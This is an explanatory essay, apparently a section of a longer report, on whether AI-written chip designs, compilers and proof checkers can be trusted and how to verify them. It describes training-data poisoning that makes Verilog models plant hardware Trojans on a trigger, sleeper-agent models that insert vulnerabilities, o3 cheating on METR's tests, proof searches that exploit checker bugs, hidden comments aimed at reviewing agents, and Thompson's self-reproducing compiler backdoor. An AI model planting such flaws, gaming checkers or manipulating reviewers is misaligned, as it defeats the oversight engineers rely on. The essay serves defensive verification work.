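Accidental flaws in AI-written hardware are common and well measured. The evidence for deliberate sabotage is much weaker, and its strength depends on who the supposed saboteur is.

Puschner's and Dorschel's teams showed how a factory or courier could tamper with a chip and how to catch it, but no one has publicly confirmed a case in which a factory secretly altered a commercial chip. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show staff of the American National Security Agency opening network equipment in transit to install implants. They altered whole devices, which is far easier than altering the gates of a chip.

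A person could also use an AI model to sabotage a design. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a survey, distinguishes accidental weaknesses from backdoors that someone plants in the training data. It cites RTL-Breaker, which showed that poisoned examples can make a model insert a flaw when a request contains a certain pattern and behave normally otherwise. *SafeTune* (2026) proposes a filter for such examples and notes that the usual benchmarks test only function, so a poisoned model could do well on them. These are laboratory results. Paria and colleagues also describe the CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenge, a student competition to insert Trojans into open designs using AI. AI may therefore reduce the expertise a saboteur needs.

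Nobody appears to have documented a model that planted a hardware Trojan on its own initiative. The closest evidence comes from software. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that a model could hide such a habit, but not that it would acquire one on its own. Agents that cheat on tests, as OpenAI's o3 did with METR's, do so to get a better score. Such cheating may produce a bad chip, but it is different from deliberate sabotage.

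A missing privilege check looks the same on a chip whether an engineer forgot it, a poisoned training example caused it or a model left it out deliberately. Investigators can question the engineer who wrote a faulty line, but if a model wrote it, they have only its logs and the explanation it generates, which is weak evidence if they suspect the model.

The checks also become less reliable. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code under review does not try to manipulate the reviewing agents, for example with instructions hidden in its comments. This is reasonable for code written by a trusted team, but much less so for code written by a model under suspicion. Error rates for accidental flaws also don't carry over to sabotage. A reviewer who catches nine in ten accidental flaws this year will probably do about as well next year, because those flaws occur without regard to what the reviewer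 looks for. A saboteur who knows the reviewer's methods would choose the kinds of flaws that the reviewer misses.

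## Whether AI-written design tools and compilers can be trusted

A saboteur who cannot get a flaw past the reviewers might alter the reviewers' tools instead. When an equivalence checker reports that two circuits match, engineers are relying on the checker, the compiler that translated it into machine code, the older compiler that translated that compiler, and the processor that ran them all. AI now writes such programs too. An engineer who uses them to check a machine-generated chip needs a reason to trust them, and if the reason is that another program checked them, the engineer needs a reason to trust that program as well.

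Accidental bugs in a synthesis program rarely go undetected, because the checker would also have to make a mistake on the same circuit. A deliberate change could affect both programs at once, and reading their source code might not reveal it.

### A change that the source code does not show

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix (not the Adrian Thompson of the tone detector), explained how this can happen. He began with a harmless case. The Unix C compiler was itself written in C, so it could compile its own source. Suppose programmers want it to accept \v as a name for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The old compiler rejects \v, so they first write the number 11 into the source and compile it. The new compiler turns \v into 11, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. The number no longer appears in the source,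 but every later compiler gets it from the one before.

A hidden function can survive in the same way. Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and made it accept an extra password. He also added code that recognised the compiler's own source and put both additions back. He compiled this once, then deleted both additions from the source. Reading the source would then reveal nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the altered compiler would restore the hidden code.

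Accounts differ on what happened next. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used the compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected the attack. Thaliaarchi's online notes, *Trusting Trust*, say that someone noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and that the programmers then rebuilt it from assembly code, removing the hidden function without knowing it was there.

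Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He warned that the same trick would work in assemblers, loaders and microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, and would be harder to detect there.

Chip design has a similar loop, because design tools run on processors that earlier design tools helped to make. A synthesis program could recognise a privilege check and weaken it, and an altered equivalence checker could fail to report the change. In principle, the resulting processor could interfere with the tools that design its successor. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this, and it would be much harder than Thompson's attack because the processor would have to recognise those tools from the instructions it runs.

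### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's paper describes a way to detect Thompson's attack, based on an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Suppose an engineer has a suspect compiler (A), its supposed source code, and a second compiler (T) from another developer. The engineer compiles A's source with T, uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again, and compares the final file with A.

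A small example shows why one compilation is not enough. To double the number in `x1`, a RISC-V compiler can add it to itself with `add x3, x1, x1`, or shift its bits one place left with `slli x3, x1, 1`, which turns 0101 (5) into 1010 (10). Suppose A is written to use the shift, T always uses the addition, and A's own source contains a line that doubles a number.

| Step | How the new file doubles the number | Is the file identical to A? |
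|---|---|---|
| Compile A's source with A | Shift | Yes, if A can reproduce itself |
| Compile A's source with T | Addition | No |
| Compile A's source with the previous result | Shift | Yes, if A contains nothing hidden |

The file from T differs from A even if nothing is wrong with A, because T generates different instructions. But the program in that file does what A's source specifies, including using shifts, so when it compiles the source again, the output should match A bit for bit. A wasn't used in the last two steps and couldn't have inserted anything, so if A contains hidden code, the files will differ.

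The method rests on four assumptions:

- T, the computers and the program that compares the files must not contain a hidden change that affects this compilation in the same way as the one suspected in A.
- T must interpret every construct in A's source as A does.
- Both compilations must use the same settings.
- The compiler must always produce the same output from the same input, so one that writes the current time into its files would need adjusting.

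T can be slow and even have bugs. Most bugs would produce a mismatch and so raise a false alarm, but a fault that T and A share could go undetected and give false reassurance.

Wheeler tried the method on the Tiny C Compiler, using GCC, a widely used free compiler, as T. He had to remove some inconsistent optimisation hints from the oldest version's source before GCC could compile it. GCC had also built the first compiler in the series under test, so the trial was a better demonstration of the procedure than of independence. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes the method in full.

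A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so any Trojan in the source will also be in the binary. Wheeler expected people to look for such problems by analysing the source, but that assumption is less safe when AI wrote the source and nobody has read it.

### Tools that AI has already written

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini described how 16 AI agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000 in model fees. The compiler, written in 100,000 lines of Rust, can build a working Linux for x86, Arm and RISC-V processors and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

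The agents got stuck on Linux because they all hit the same bug at the same time and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. His test program compiled a random selection of Linux's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, at least one of the new compiler's files had caused the failure, and testing further mixtures narrowed the search. With a single bad file among 1,024, halving the candidates each time would find it in ten builds. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files came from the new compiler, so the agents also had to look for such pairs.

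GCC contributed more to the result than the phrase "from scratch" suggests. It served as the reference, supplied the assembler and linker for the demonstration, and still compiles a small part of Linux's startup code on x86. Even with optimisation on, the new compiler produces slower code than GCC does with optimisation off. Carlini found the project exciting but was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never personally verified. Chris Lattner, creator of the LLVM compiler framework, was generally impressed by the code, according to Willison (2026). Lattner argued that automating implementation makes design and stewardship more important.

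This compiler compiles C but is written in Rust, so it cannot by itself carry Thompson's trick from one version to the next, though the Rust compiler that built it could.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeTensor* that AI agents at Nvidia also wrote a system for running neural networks, in about two months. It has about 92,000 lines of code, not counting a separate collection of GPU programs, and another 54,000 lines of tests. People set the goals but did not review individual changes or run the tests. The agents wrote the tests alongside the code, but they also compared selected operations with PyTorch, an established system. Such comparisons can miss bugs. In one case, an operation could match the reference when run once, but training went wrong many steps later because the software had reused GPU memory without clearing it.

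So far, AI has mostly modified design tools that people wrote. Cui and colleagues had agents repair reported faults in CIRCT, an open-source hardware compiler, and adjust a processor simulator to match the RTL of the BOOM processor. Their framework isolates the agents from the other tools, but they assume a model may be unreliable, not malicious. Igor Markov told Tom's Hardware that AI also helps with an earlier step, turning informal descriptions of a chip's power wiring into formal ones for the tools. The work now takes a couple of hours instead of a couple of days, but someone still has to check the output. An error at that step would be easy to miss later, because the tools would treat the faulty description as correct.

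### Whether two tools from one model are independent

Cheap compilers could make Wheeler's method more practical. He suggests writing T from scratch if no suitable compiler exists, since T can be slow and has to compile only one program. For $20,000, a company could commission a compiler just to check another one. If people wrote the suspect compiler long ago, an AI-written T would be a useful check on it, provided T did not use the suspect's assembler and linker.

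The comparison would be weaker if the same model wrote both compilers. In C, −7 ÷ 2 is −3, but Python's whole-number division gives −4. Suppose the model confused the two rules in both compilers, and A's source divided a negative number somewhere. T would build a program with the same mistake as A, so the final files would match and the error would go unnoticed. A poisoned model could likewise put the same hidden change in both compilers.

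Nobody appears to have measured how often compilers written by the same model share faults. Models often give the same wrong answers to test questions, so the compilers' faults are unlikely to be fully independent. But the mistakes are not always identical, since Hickey's three checkers, built by different Claude agents, gave conflicting results twice. Two tools from one model therefore protect against accidental faults better than one does, but their agreement is poor evidence against sabotage by the model or whoever trained it.

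Wheeler recommends that T differ from A in more than authorship. T can run on another kind of processor and operating system, or work from a rearranged copy of the source that might not activate a hidden trigger. It can also be much older than A, because an attacker could hardly have planted a trigger for a compiler that did not yet exist. Compilers that predate code-writing language models are therefore useful for checking AI-written ones. Wheeler advises using copies on protected original media, since someone could have altered a download.

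### Proof checkers and their bad summer

Hickey relied on a small checker instead of the models that wrote his proofs, and engineers could do the same with design tools. A synthesis program could produce a netlist with a proof that it matches the RTL, and a SAT solver can output a proof for a much simpler program to check. Engineers could then use machine-generated tools without reading their code.

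Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that independent checkers, as well as Lean's own kernel, can validate Lean proofs. Carneiro writes that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel partly because of periodic reports that Rocq, an older system, had accepted invalid proofs.

Such faults are called soundness bugs, and they are serious because a single contradiction makes everything provable. If a checker accepted 0 = 1, someone could add 8 to both sides to get 8 = 9, then prove that a circuit that outputs 9 for 5 + 3 is a correct adder.

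In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The proof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. Passages from the official postmortem, included in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describe how Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and how Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel bug an hour after his report.

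This was one of at least five such faults that Lean's developers fixed that summer. The table is based on the Lean Language Reference's release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

| Fixed in | Fault | Found by | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, July | A kernel fault that needed a malicious program running alongside the kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The recommended procedure for untrusted proofs was safe |
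| 4.32.2, July | An incomplete check on nested data types | Ramana Kumar | nanoda lacked this fault but had another |
| 4.34.0, September | Answers that depended on what the kernel had compared earlier | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 4.34.0, September | A missing check on whether something was a proposition | Selsam, with the same models | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
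| 4.34.0, September | A 32-bit counter that overflowed and corrupted memory | Selsam, with the same models | Checkers that did not use Lean's runtime were safe |

The second checker did not stop Kumar's proof, which exploited an unrelated bug in each checker. If two checkers each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million, but an attacker who knows a bug in each can get past both every time. The missing check on propositions is a different problem, because separate developers had left the same gap. Even so, more checkers make an attack harder. Lean (2026) lists four and invites anyone to submit another. The list includes lean4lean, which its developers believe did not have that gap.

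Several faults lay outside the few thousand lines that a careful reader would examine. The counter was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software beneath the kernel. By default, Lean 4.34.0 also will not build with older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean accept false results. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because the mathematical description of a function for cutting up text differed from the code that ran.

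That spring, the blog kirancodes had reported a similar problem in a compression library that ten agents had written and proved correct in Lean. A crafted file could make Lean's runtime write past the end of a block of memory. A commenter on Hacker News objected that the bug was in the runtime, not the kernel, so the proofs were sound. The objection was fair for that bug, but in the later counter fault, a runtime error led to a proof of a contradiction.

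These bugs don't cast much doubt on ordinary proofs such as Hickey's. The three faults fixed in September needed deliberately constructed input, which nobody would write by accident while proving a theorem about a switching network. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different precautions for honest and possibly malicious proofs. Proofs from an AI system need the stricter precautions whenever its training or instructions reward acceptance by the checker, because a search for any proof that passes may find a fault in the checker without any intent to deceive. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from one of the faults in the table. But the same kind of search also found the faults, and the developers fixed them.

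### Starting from a program that people can read

A proof checker is still a program that some compiler translated, and that compiler was usually compiled by an earlier one. People can end this chain by starting from machine code short enough to check by hand. The free-software project GNU Guix did this in 2023, when it built its software collection from a seed program of 357 bytes. The seed reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the bytes they represent, so the digits 08 become a byte with the value eight.

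With this program, a person can write a slightly more capable translator as digits with comments, and use that to build a simple assembler. The assembler builds a small C compiler, which builds a larger one, and the chain eventually reaches GCC. At every step, people can read the source of the new program, and they have already checked the tool that translates it. The original seed program is 714 digits long, and someone could compare it with a processor manual in a day or so.

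The task is larger than the figure of 357 bytes suggests. The intermediate programs have many thousands of lines of source code, and GCC has millions. The Guix build also used an existing operating system and a large ready-made program to run the steps. Everything ran on ordinary processors, where Thompson's warning about microcode still applies. The best protection is to repeat the build on several unrelated processors, including old ones, and check that the final files are identical.

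### How little people would have to read

For a machine-generated computer, the chain could stop long before GCC, at a proof checker. The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite is short, but it is written in Python, whose standard interpreter has hundreds of thousands of lines. A checker in a simpler language would be longer but depend on much less code. A short checker can also have bugs. A commenter on RebelPotato's forum thread claims that Metamath checkers have had soundness bugs because few people read them.

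Engineers would also need to run the checker on a processor they trusted. A small RISC-V core designed by people, running on FPGAs from two different makers, would be more realistic than the MOS 6502, which is attractive because it has been fully mapped but runs at about 1 MHz. A check that takes a minute at 3 GHz would take at least two days on the 6502, and in practice far longer, because it handles only eight bits at a time and can address only 64 kilobytes of memory.

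The seed, the simple translators and the proof checker might total around ten thousand lines, which a small team could read carefully. That figure is a rough guess, because nobody has assembled such a system for a whole computer. Once the team had read those parts, the compilers, the synthesis software, the RTL and the proofs could all be machine-generated without anyone reading them. Engineers would still have to check the factory's measurements and the finished chip physically.

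People would also have to read the specification, which AI cannot shorten without limit because it must cover everything the machine's users care about. The specification for a small embedded processor might take a few dozen pages. If the computer had to run today's Arm software, specifying the instruction set alone would take more than 2,500 pages, far more than the checker and everything beneath it.
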